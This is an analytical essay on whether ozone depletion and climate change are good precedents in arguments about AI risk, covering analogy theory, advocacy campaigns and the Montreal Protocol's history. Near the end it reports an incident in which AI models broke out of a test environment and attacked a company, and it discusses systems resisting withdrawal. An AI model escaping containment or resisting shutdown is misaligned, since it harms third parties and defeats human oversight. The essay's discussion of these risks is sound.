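# Climate Change and Ozone Depletion as Models in Arguments about AI Risk

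## The ozone and climate cases, and how an argument from precedent works

In both ozone depletion and climate change, industrial gases altered the atmosphere of the whole planet and governments negotiated treaties in response. Both cases come up often in debates about artificial intelligence. AI risk proponents argue that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, and that this calls for action now. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as proof that nations can act in time. They also liken AI to climate change, and some want an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

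AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. People concerned about AI risk fear that no one will be able to control such systems, which could then disempower or kill humanity while pursuing goals that nobody intended. Many also worry that people will use less powerful models to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

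### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), about 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground, where it shields the surface from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Ozone blocks all of the most damaging wavelengths, UV-C, but only some UV-B, so a thinner ozone layer lets more UV-B through. In people, excessive UV-B raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and weakens the immune system, as the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains. It also damages plants.

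Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, date from 1928. Chemists wanted a replacement for the hazardous substances then used in home refrigerators, and by the middle of the century manufacturers were putting CFCs into air conditioners, plastics and hairspray. Their great commercial virtue was that they react with almost nothing, and the same property allows them to reach the stratosphere intact. The process, following NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, runs like this:

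1. CFCs escape into the air from spray cans, refrigerators and foams.
2. They accumulate in the lower atmosphere, because they are unreactive and barely dissolve in rain or seawater. Winds spread them around the globe.
3. Air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere.
4. Ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart, which releases chlorine in reactive forms.
5. The chlorine destroys ozone.
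6. After some years the air sinks again, and rain washes the chlorine out.

The fifth step does so much damage because chlorine is a catalyst, so it takes part in the reaction and comes out unchanged. Over most of the globe, the main cycle has two reactions.

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Trace amounts of chlorine can thin the entire ozone layer because each chlorine atom can destroy ozone repeatedly. The atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. According to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another gas interrupts the cycle,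 and many thousands during its whole stay in the stratosphere.

Over Antarctica the chemistry is a little different and much faster. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so the cycle above runs slowly. But in the extreme cold of winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces lead to large amounts of ClO. Pairs of ClO molecules join up, sunlight splits the pairs, and the freed chlorine destroys more ozone. Because this cycle needs sunlight, little ozone is lost during the polar night. When the Sun returns, ozone can disappear at 2 to 3% a day. This causes the ozone hole, which is a severe seasonal thinning rather than a literal hole.

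### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the ground and the sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that infrared and re-emits it in all directions, including back down. With more carbon dioxide in the air, the heat that escapes to space leaves from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two balance again.

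The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, mainly because of burning coal, oil and gas. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of most of the world's energy supply, whereas CFCs were chemicals that companies made on purpose for a limited set of products.

The two problems are linked because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, not because heat comes in through the ozone hole, as people sometimes suppose. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist known for explaining the ozone hole, estimated in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Rising to the climate challenge with Susan Solomon* (2024) that phasing out CFCs will have spared the world about a degree of warming by 2050. The ozone treaty therefore also limits climate change, though that was not its purpose, which makes it harder to treat ozone as a clean success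 and climate as a clean failure.

The landmark dates are these:

- **1974:** Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the paper warning that CFCs will build up in the atmosphere and destroy ozone.
- **1985:** British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica.
- **1987:** Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. Later amendments phase them out.
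- **1988:** Two UN agencies found the IPCC.
- **1992:** Governments adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which sets a general goal and a process for negotiating further agreements.
- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol gives developed countries binding emission targets.
- **2015:** Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets and report on them.

### Testing an argument from precedent

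An argument from precedent uses what happened in a past case to draw a conclusion about what can or should happen in a present one. In an example from Aristotle, the speaker argues that the Athenians should not fight their neighbours, the Thebans, because the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, was an evil to Thebes. The philosopher Paul Bartha points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) that this argument relies on a general claim, that fighting neighbours is an evil. Either the arguer has separate grounds for that claim, in which case the Phocian war adds nothing, or the claim is a generalisation from one war. Arguments that treat the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for AI face the same problem.

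Philosophers usually treat such reasoning as argument by analogy. The arguer notes that a familiar case (the source) and an unfamiliar one (the target) are alike in certain known respects, and infers that the target also has some further feature of the source. To sort the evidence, the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse later took up. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart.

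In both the ozone and AI cases, private companies make the product and the feared harm crosses borders. These similarities are part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the difference between a CFC, which is a specific chemical, and AI, which is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. The threat of trade restrictions helped bring reluctant governments into the ozone treaty, but it is not yet known whether it would do the same for an AI treaty, so this point belongs for now to the neutral analogy.

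Bartha gives several reasons not to judge an analogy by counting the items in each column. There is no agreed way to count similarities, since one can split or merge them at will. People who present an analogy also select them for a purpose, with advocates stressing the similarities and critics the differences. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this shared logic is no reason to think that congruent line segments do too.

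Hesse answered that the shared features must be causally related, within the source case, to the feature the arguer wants to carry over. The target must also have every essential property of the source. Physicists, for example, developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

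Bartha thinks this is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that they also shared a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but his argument was still good. People also can't tell which differences are essential until they know what the analogy is for. Rectangles and boxes differ in many basic ways, but the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is a fair reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with the same surface area.

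Bartha's own account therefore sets two conditions. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, which Bartha calls the prior association. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. Easwaran explains, in a review of Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, that this divides features into critical and secondary ones. A conclusion is plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ on any other. Secondary features only make the analogy stronger or weaker.

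Shared features support a conclusion only if they helped to produce the outcome in the first case and no difference blocks them in the second. Some popular objections fail this test as badly as some popular analogies do. For example, software is not a gas, but that difference alone is irrelevant. An analogy requires the same system of relations in both cases, but the things related can be very different, as Gentner (2025) explains from a cognitive science perspective in *Analogy*.

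People often learn which differences matter only by investigating. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on their axes. Easwaran traces the later history of this argument as applied to Mars. It lost much of its force when scientists found that Mars lacks liquid water, and regained some when they learned that Mars had liquid water billions of years ago. The cold also seemed a serious objection until biologists found organisms living in Antarctic ice and rock.

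Analogies from treaties are harder to assess than analogies from rectangles or planets. A proof in geometry shows exactly which features produce the result, and a laboratory can vary one condition at a time, but nobody can rerun the 1980s without the ozone hole, or with a chemical industry that had no substitutes to sell. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that scholars repeatedly worry about having only a single case and no way to observe what would have happened otherwise. For ozone, Bartha's prior association is already in dispute before AI enters the discussion, because most of the serious disagreement about the lessons of the Montreal Protocol is about why it worked.

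### Possible and likely

A precedent can serve as proof that something is possible or as evidence that it is likely. The sentence "Montreal succeeded, so an AI treaty can succeed" can be read either way.

The premise is sound, if "succeeded" means that the treaty cut the chemicals and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (Stimson Center, 2024), itself an argument from precedent in another field, cites the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, which projects recovery by the middle of the century. The ozone hole varies a good deal from year to year. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and peaked at 10.5 million square miles (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, ABC News, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributed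 the greater loss to weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

Suppose first that the sentence is a reply to someone who says that governments never jointly phase out a profitable product in response to scientists' warnings. The Montreal Protocol refutes that claim because a single counterexample is enough, regardless of why the treaty worked or how closely CFCs resemble AI. But the sceptic can retreat to a narrower claim, that governments will never do this for a technology as useful and strategically important as AI, and the Protocol is not a counterexample to that.

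Even so, a precedent used this way can change what people are willing to discuss. Hatz found that authors cite early plans for international control of atomic energy to make bold proposals for AI respectable, although the best known of those plans, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. They also use nuclear history to warn about what not to try, and neither use requires nuclear technology and AI to be much alike.

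The claim that an AI treaty would probably succeed is much stronger, and the whole test applies to it. The speaker has to explain why the Montreal Protocol worked. The Stimson Center's candidate explanations include restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, a fund that helped developing countries comply, flexible timetables, independent expert panels, and an industry that had few producers and found alternatives to sell. For each factor, the speaker must show that it contributed to the protocol's success, that AI has a counterpart, and that nothing about AI would stop the counterpart from working.

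Countries in the Montreal Protocol report how much of each chemical they produce and trade, but much of the literature that Hatz reviews holds that software is far harder to monitor than physical material. This difference blocks the inference from ozone to AI if reliable reporting was critical to the treaty's success, but it is secondary if the treaty would have worked about as well with patchy reporting. Some scholars in Hatz's review answer that inspectors could track the advanced chips on which AI systems run, much as countries track chemicals under the ozone treaty. The history of that treaty can't settle whether they are right, because the answer depends on facts about chips and inspections.

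Bartha would not expect even a successful analogy to show how probable its conclusion is. On Easwaran's reading, an analogy can at most show that a conclusion deserves investigation, which is more than showing that it is possible but much less than showing that it is likely. A car buyer, for example, keeps a second car on the list because it matches the first on everything known so far. An AI risk proponent who wants to show that a conclusion is likely also needs other evidence, such as the general record of treaties or what governments are now saying about AI.

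Arguments from failure, such as "Kyoto failed, so an AI treaty will fail," have the same form as the hopeful ones and need the same account of causes. They can't usefully fall back on the weaker claim that treaties can fail, because everybody already agrees with it. Kyoto is therefore worth citing only if it provides evidence about the odds of failure or shows a particular mistake to avoid.

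## Who cites climate and ozone, and what they want to prove

In October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called on the world to take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying that countries took too long to coordinate on climate, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". Hassabis thought industry oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023).

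Hassabis compared AI to climate change to argue that AI risk should rank with climate change, that governments should act now, and that they should copy a climate institution. People who cite the ozone treaty mostly want to show that countries are capable of agreeing at all. These conclusions need different evidence. Whether AI risk ranks with climate change depends on how bad the two dangers are, and the history of climate diplomacy is almost irrelevant to that. Diplomatic history matters heavily for the claim that countries can agree, which could be true even if AI turned out to be fairly safe.

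### Equal priority

The best-known statement comparing AI with other global risks does not mention climate change. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hassabis signed it, though he told the Guardian that he was not in the "pessimistic" camp (Milmo, *Hope or horror?*, 2023).

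The sentence gives no reason for leaving out climate, and the organisers do not seem to have published one. "Such as" leaves the list open. One guess is that a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity within months, which is closer to what the signatories feared from AI than a century of warming is. Another is that climate change divides American voters and the organisers wanted signatures from everyone. Signing did not commit anyone to keeping climate out of the argument, and five months later Hassabis used it as the obvious example when he wanted to warn about delay.

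Other appeals include climate change. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, cited the 2023 statement when they called for global rules on AI. In February 2024 they joined in the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, which names the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI" as threats to all humanity. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who then chaired the group, signed it. The Elders justify the grouping partly by saying that no country can tackle such risks alone, but problems that need the same remedy can differ enormously in size.

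Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in and advises AI firms, argues for parity in more detail in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026). He contrasts what governments have built for climate (the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, mandatory company disclosures, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending) with what exists for loss of control over AI: a handful of underfunded safety institutes, voluntary commitments by companies, and a research community small enough to "fit in a single conference hall". He considers climate change the stronger known risk, and AI more uncertain but potentially more harmful. The right response to that uncertainty, he says, "is not to choose between them".

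The gap in effort is real. His claim that no binding treaty exists has one apparent exception, the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. But the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it does little about the danger that worries him. The problem with his argument is that a gap in spending is evidence of neglect only if the two risks are comparable. People would object to governments spending less on asteroid defence than on road safety only if they already thought asteroids were as dangerous as cars.

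Some environmentalists have also come to rank AI alongside climate change as a threat. Jonathon Porritt, a veteran British campaigner, used to answer questions about AI by talking about its energy and water use. After studying the subject more seriously, he wrote in *Calling the Odds on Doomsday* that AI was "right up there with both the climate crisis and the threat of nuclear warfare" as an existential risk.

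Listeners take different things from the comparison depending on how bad they think climate change is. Barak Gila, a former software engineer writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it to reassure people that AI risk, like climate change, is "real, but not existential". He believes this even though he expects companies and armies to make heavy use of AI agents whose goals nobody can precisely set. He would already agree with an AI risk proponent who told him that AI is as serious as climate change.

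### Urgency

In a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, an energy policy researcher describes AI as "like climate change on steroids". The writer considers the danger global, possibly irreversible, and existential even if the chance of the worst outcome is small. Much of the article draws more ordinary lessons from energy, such as paying communities that host data centres and planning for displaced workers. The writer's main point about catastrophe is that work to reduce AI's risks has to begin immediately, because some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years, whereas the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away.

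The case for urgency here depends on a difference between AI and climate change. The similarities only show that the danger would be worth preventing. If the forecasts of a few years are wrong, the case for acting this year is much weaker.

Hassabis instead used climate as an example of the harm that delay causes. That argument can hold even if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because governments took decades to act on climate and could take decades to act on AI. But it also requires a reason to think that early action on AI would have the right target. Scientists already knew in the 1980s which gases to cut, while people worried about AI still disagree about which systems or capabilities to restrict.

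The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The prohibitions could cover giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, who both held posts at the IPCC.

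### Whether countries can agree

The same campaign cites the Montreal Protocol in its FAQ, under "Are international AI red lines even possible?" The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, answer that international cooperation on red lines is "entirely achievable". They credit the Protocol with averting a global environmental catastrophe and cite seven other agreements, including the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the landmine ban and the recent high seas treaty.

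The list is enough to show that binding international rules are possible. But the organisers go further, writing that humanity "has consistently come together" to make binding rules when inaction would be catastrophic. A list of successes cannot support that claim, because it doesn't show how often countries fail. Some of the entries are also weaker than the heading suggests. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention against such weapons.

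Robinson later took up the question of feasibility with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Both signed the red lines call. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) introduce their case by citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that "we have governed" before. "Governed" suits these precedents better than "solved" would, because treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without removing them, and decades of health rules did not stop Covid-19.

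The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, relies much more heavily on ozone. In a September 2025 episode of its podcast, Your Undivided Attention, hosts Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin interviewed the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon about the Montreal Protocol as "kind of a blueprint" for AI. Harris hoped above all that the episode would break "the spell we're under of inevitability", the belief that nobody can redirect AI's development.

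The episode's web page, Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), wrongly describes representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" coming together in Montreal in 1987 to sign the agreement. The UN had 159 members then and has 193 now. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, lists 24 states and the European Economic Community as signing on 16 September 1987. Another 21 states signed over the following year. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

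The figure of 198 is the number of parties the treaty eventually reached, as the NUS Centre for International Law recorded in October 2019. They include the European Union and several parties that are not UN members, such as the Cook Islands, Niue and the Holy See. Harris said 190 at one point in the recording, and a correction on the page changes this to 198 "signatory countries", which repeats the mistake. Solomon was about right when she spoke in the interview of "some 25 countries" at the start.

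The true number makes the Protocol a less remarkable precedent but probably a more useful one. Few countries can build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and the ozone treaty shows that a small group can begin and let the rest join later. But the group has to include the countries that matter most. Solomon recalls that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs, nearly all in the United States, Europe and Japan, whose governments signed on the first day. China stayed out of the ozone treaty until 1991 without wrecking it, but an AI treaty could hardly go four years without China, since Chinese companies build some of the most capable models.

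Harris also pointed to the treaty's 2016 amendment on HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. He called cooperation between the United States and China on that amendment "a very important precedent people need to believe for AI". The two governments did cooperate, but by Solomon's account the chemical industry wanted the change. The amendment is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree when their companies are willing, but poor evidence that they could agree if it would cost those companies a lot of money. Solomon saw "a big difference" with AI, because AI companies are thinking about the enormous sums they expect to make, and she concluded that the public would have to push harder.

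The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI*, a newsletter that accompanied the episode, draws the broader lesson that "when we see a crisis clearly, we can solve it". Climate change is a counterexample, because governments have had clear scientific reports on it since 1990 and emissions have still risen for most of that time. Harris and Raskin also concluded from the Protocol that people can act before they get hurt. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is gloomier and says rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

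### Copying an institution

IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that Hassabis wanted to begin with an AI version of the IPCC. He also hoped for equivalents of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to research AI safety, and of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chatonsky asks for an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence" and calls the IPCC the most successful institutional response to a complex global risk ever built. The UN has already set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI.

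Citing climate both as the failure to avoid and as the source of the institution to copy creates some tension, but the two uses are compatible. The IPCC has no power to cut emissions, so it could have done its job well even though governments did theirs badly. In that case, however, a copy of the IPCC would not by itself prevent a repeat of the delay that Hassabis complained about. The short timelines behind the case for urgency also count against a close copy, because the IPCC takes several years over each main report and Chatonsky wants an AI panel to report about every six months.

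### What the climate comparison asserts

Across these appeals, people who compare AI to climate change attribute five features to both. Different arguments depend on each.

| Feature | The claim about AI | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Global reach | A system built in one country could harm people everywhere | The case for a treaty, and for an international scientific panel over national ones |
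| Cost borne by others | A company keeps the profits of moving fast and shares the danger with everyone | The case for binding rules and penalties, since voluntary restraint would fail |
| Irreversibility | People could not recall a superintelligence that had escaped their control | Arguments about points of no return, and for acting before proof |
| Small chance of extreme loss | Even an unlikely extinction justifies expensive precautions | The case for acting under uncertainty, and for scientists to warn the public early |
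| Long neglect | Governments ignored climate scientists and are now ignoring AI researchers | The case for urgency, and the hope that a visible disaster will end the neglect |

Global reach is the least controversial feature, and it does little to show how large the danger is. The second feature applies only partly to AI. The owner of a coal plant suffers a tiny fraction of the damage the plant does, so knowing more about the damage gives the owner little reason to stop. If an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too, so a company that was sure of this outcome would have a selfish reason to stop. The problem with AI therefore comes more from disagreement about the odds and from each company's belief that a rival will go ahead anyway. The comparison with pollution is much closer for lesser harms, such as a cyberattack on somebody else's power grid.

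In the podcast, Solomon suggested testing for irreversibility by asking "how hard is this thing to unwind if we're making a mistake". CFCs and carbon dioxide are hard to unwind because they stay in the air for so long. Software leaves nothing similar behind, and most AI products would be easy to withdraw. The claim about AI is that a sufficiently capable system would resist withdrawal, which is a prediction about behaviour and needs its own evidence.

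The fourth feature has the most developed theory behind it. The article in Resources takes it from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in "Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon" (2014) that climate risks are uncertain enough, and potentially catastrophic enough, to justify strong policy. The reasoning starts from expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

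expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Suppose a planner compares possible losses of 1, 10 and 100 by multiplying each by its probability. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely, the results are in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, and the planner can more or less ignore the worst case. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, the ratio is 1 : 2 : 4, and the worst case matters most even though it is still the least likely. A distribution has a fat tail when the odds of extreme outcomes shrink slowly in this way. Weitzman worried that the odds of extreme warming might shrink more slowly than the damage grows.

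The same argument can easily be made about AI, but the probability estimates have a different basis. Climate scientists estimate the odds of extreme warming from physics, temperature records and evidence about ancient climates, and they still disagree about those odds. For AI, people mostly rely on expert judgement. Chatonsky cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within thirty years at 10 to 20%. A proponent can leave open whether the chance is 1% or 20%, but has to show that it isn't negligible. If a vanishingly small probability were enough, any imaginable catastrophe would justify enormous spending.

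### Does AI risk rank with climate change?

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), six philosophers and computer scientists, argue that any rational estimate of p(doom), the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is "minuscule". In their view, ranking AI with climate change puts a speculative danger beside a measured one. They also argue that the race to build AI makes climate change worse.

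Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that a significant p(doom) depends on companies soon achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The main reason given for expecting this is that AI already does much of AI research and will soon do all of it. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict full automation by 2028, followed by very rapid progress. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of better hardware, data, training environments or ideas from cognitive science. Nobody can give a precise road map, so the companies are counting on AI systems to work out how to reach AGI. Hattiangadi and colleagues ask why, if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines they build would know how.

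People have built machines that do things their builders can't, such as the best chess programs, which their programmers could never have beaten. By early 2026 there was also at least a little evidence that AI systems could find the way to AGI, though Hattiangadi and colleagues see none. Chatonsky notes that in February OpenAI described one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself", because engineers had used it to debug its own training and diagnose its own test results.

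The objectors are right that AI's ability to write and debug code doesn't show that it can take over all of AI research. Testing an idea for a better model may take weeks on expensive hardware, and any of the listed bottlenecks could still turn out to be real.

Even without that evidence, the conclusion would not follow. The premises are that nobody knows what an intelligence explosion requires and that unknown obstacles may exist. These support the objectors' phrase "highly uncertain" but not "vanishingly slim", because someone who doesn't know whether an obstacle exists can't be nearly sure that it does. If the chance is merely small, the argument from extreme loss applies again. The writer in Resources admits not knowing how likely the catastrophes are, and thinks even a small chance is reason enough to start building guardrails.

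Hattiangadi and colleagues also reject how newspapers described a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that the models had no intentions and merely pursued a task in a way their designers had not foreseen, as even robot vacuum cleaners do. They hold OpenAI fully responsible. An AI risk proponent can accept nearly all of this. The danger Chatonsky describes requires no malice. He compares it to people building a house on top of an ants' nest, and a system that pursues a task by unforeseen means is close to what he fears. The two sides still dispute whether such behaviour becomes catastrophic in more capable systems.

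Climate change and AI risk both have measured and speculative parts. Warming is measured, and so are the capabilities of AI systems, if less well. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a UN report that warming could reach 2.8 degrees by the end of the century, but when they write that climate change "poses an existential risk to humanity", they move from the measured part of the climate problem to its speculative tail, which resembles p(doom). The known harms of climate change are a far stronger reason to give it priority, because they don't depend on an estimate of the odds of extinction.

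On the claim that AI worsens the climate, the authors expect AI's energy demand to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. They do not specify whether the 3% refers to all energy or only to electricity, which makes up about a fifth of the energy people use. Either way, AI would add to a problem with mostly other causes, but at a time when emissions need to fall quickly.

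People who warn about AI risk have no reason to resist this point. If building ever larger AI systems raises both emissions and the risk of losing control, there are two reasons to slow down. The point conflicts more with the view that AI companies should hurry because AGI will solve the climate crisis. Hattiangadi and colleagues see little reason to think anyone will build such a system before it is too late.

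## Did the Montreal Protocol come before the harm?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin took the Montreal Protocol as evidence that people can act before they get hurt. Benedick (2005), the diplomat who led the American side in the negotiations, made a similar claim to the US Senate. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, he called the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" and denied that it was a response to damage. The Stimson Center instead describes the world as responding to "a problem discovered in 1985", the ozone hole.

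If Benedick is right, the treaty is a precedent for acting on a prediction, but if the Stimson Center is right, it shows only that governments can react quickly once they can see the damage. The dates give some support to both views, because governments acted in several steps between 1978 and 1992 and "harm" can mean anything from a low instrument reading to a case of skin cancer.

### The 1974 theory and the spray-can ban

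Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in Nature in June 1974. They calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that even if emissions stayed constant, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They thought this would probably release more chlorine than the stratosphere could absorb without serious effects on ozone.

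Molina and Rowland's paper in Nature described a mechanism for ozone loss and warned that any effect would probably keep growing for some time after people noticed it. The paper reported no loss of ozone and gave no figure for future loss. Later accounts give conflicting figures. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) says the two chemists predicted a decline of 7 to 13% over a century, while in Drollette's *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon remembers "a few percent".

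Within a few years, American regulators acted on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone debate. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, endorsed the theory but recommended postponing regulation. Two federal agencies still proposed a phase-out the next month, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in October 1978. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reported at the time that most European countries and Japan were more cautious.

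The spray-can ban is the clearest example in this history of a government acting on theory alone. It was fairly cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or sell roll-ons and sticks. The ban spared refrigerants and other uses because industry said they would be harder to replace (NASA 2023). In a March 1988 talk, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Daniel Albritton, an atmospheric scientist who advised the American negotiators at Montreal, said that world emissions dipped until about 1983 and that production then began to rise again by several percent a year.

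### The forecasts rise and fall

The Academy's panels estimated the "eventual" loss of ozone, meaning the loss once the atmosphere had come into balance with continuing emissions. In 1976 they put it at 7.5%. In 1979 they raised it to 16.5%, with half of that loss expected within thirty years, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). A minister told Parliament that British government scientists had reached similar numbers from much the same evidence but had less confidence in them (Hansard, 1979).

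Then the estimates of ozone loss fell. For the talks that led to the Vienna Convention, UNEP gave governments a range of 3 to 10% for the two main CFCs, plus about a third more for related chemicals. By 1984, according to Reason, the Academy had concluded that total ozone might even increase.

Estimates of ozone loss fell partly because laboratory measurements improved. The chemistry involves about 200 reactions, and most of the improved measurements of their speeds happened to lower the estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Increases in carbon dioxide and methane probably explain some of the rest of the fall, since both gases partly offset the effect of chlorine on ozone.

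Rowland complained that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers", but the low estimates also made waiting look sensible to people outside the industry. Although Robert Watson, who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, believed the danger was serious, in 1984 he sided with industry in asking that further bans wait for more research. A fair-minded reader of the Academy's reports could have concluded that year that the problem was smaller than scientists had thought a decade earlier.

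### Vienna and Halley Bay, 1985

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. They recognised ozone depletion as a problem and promised to cooperate on it, but accepted no limits on CFCs.

The ozone hole became public knowledge about two months later. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported measurements from Halley Bay, a British research station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. When measurements in Antarctica began in the 1950s, spring values were around 300 units, according to NOAA, and the October average at Halley was still about 300 in 1975. By 1984 it had dropped below 200.

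Ozone varies from year to year, so averages over several years show trends more reliably. Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues noted in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) that October ozone at Halley was 30% lower in 1980–84 than in 1957–73. They found no comparable drop in other seasons.

The British team had first noticed the low values in 1982. Joseph Farman initially distrusted them, and when he wrote to ask NASA's satellite scientists whether they were seeing the same thing, he got no reply. NASA had the readings, but Benedick says computers had automatically rejected any values so far below the forecasts. According to NASA's own history, it was people who saw the odd readings and assumed that the instrument was at fault. After the paper came out, some scientists still assumed that the British "must just be wrong", as Solomon recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan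 Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021).

### Why the models missed the hole

Modellers expected ozone to thin slowly over the whole globe. Watson's international assessment of January 1986 still forecast losses of 5 to 8% worldwide by the end of the 21st century, and up to 14% near the poles. By then, spring ozone at Halley had already fallen by about a third.

Farman and colleagues pointed to one weakness in recent assessments, which had relied on models of a single column of air at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo. People had accepted the results as estimates for the whole world, even though nothing like a polar winter occurs at that latitude.

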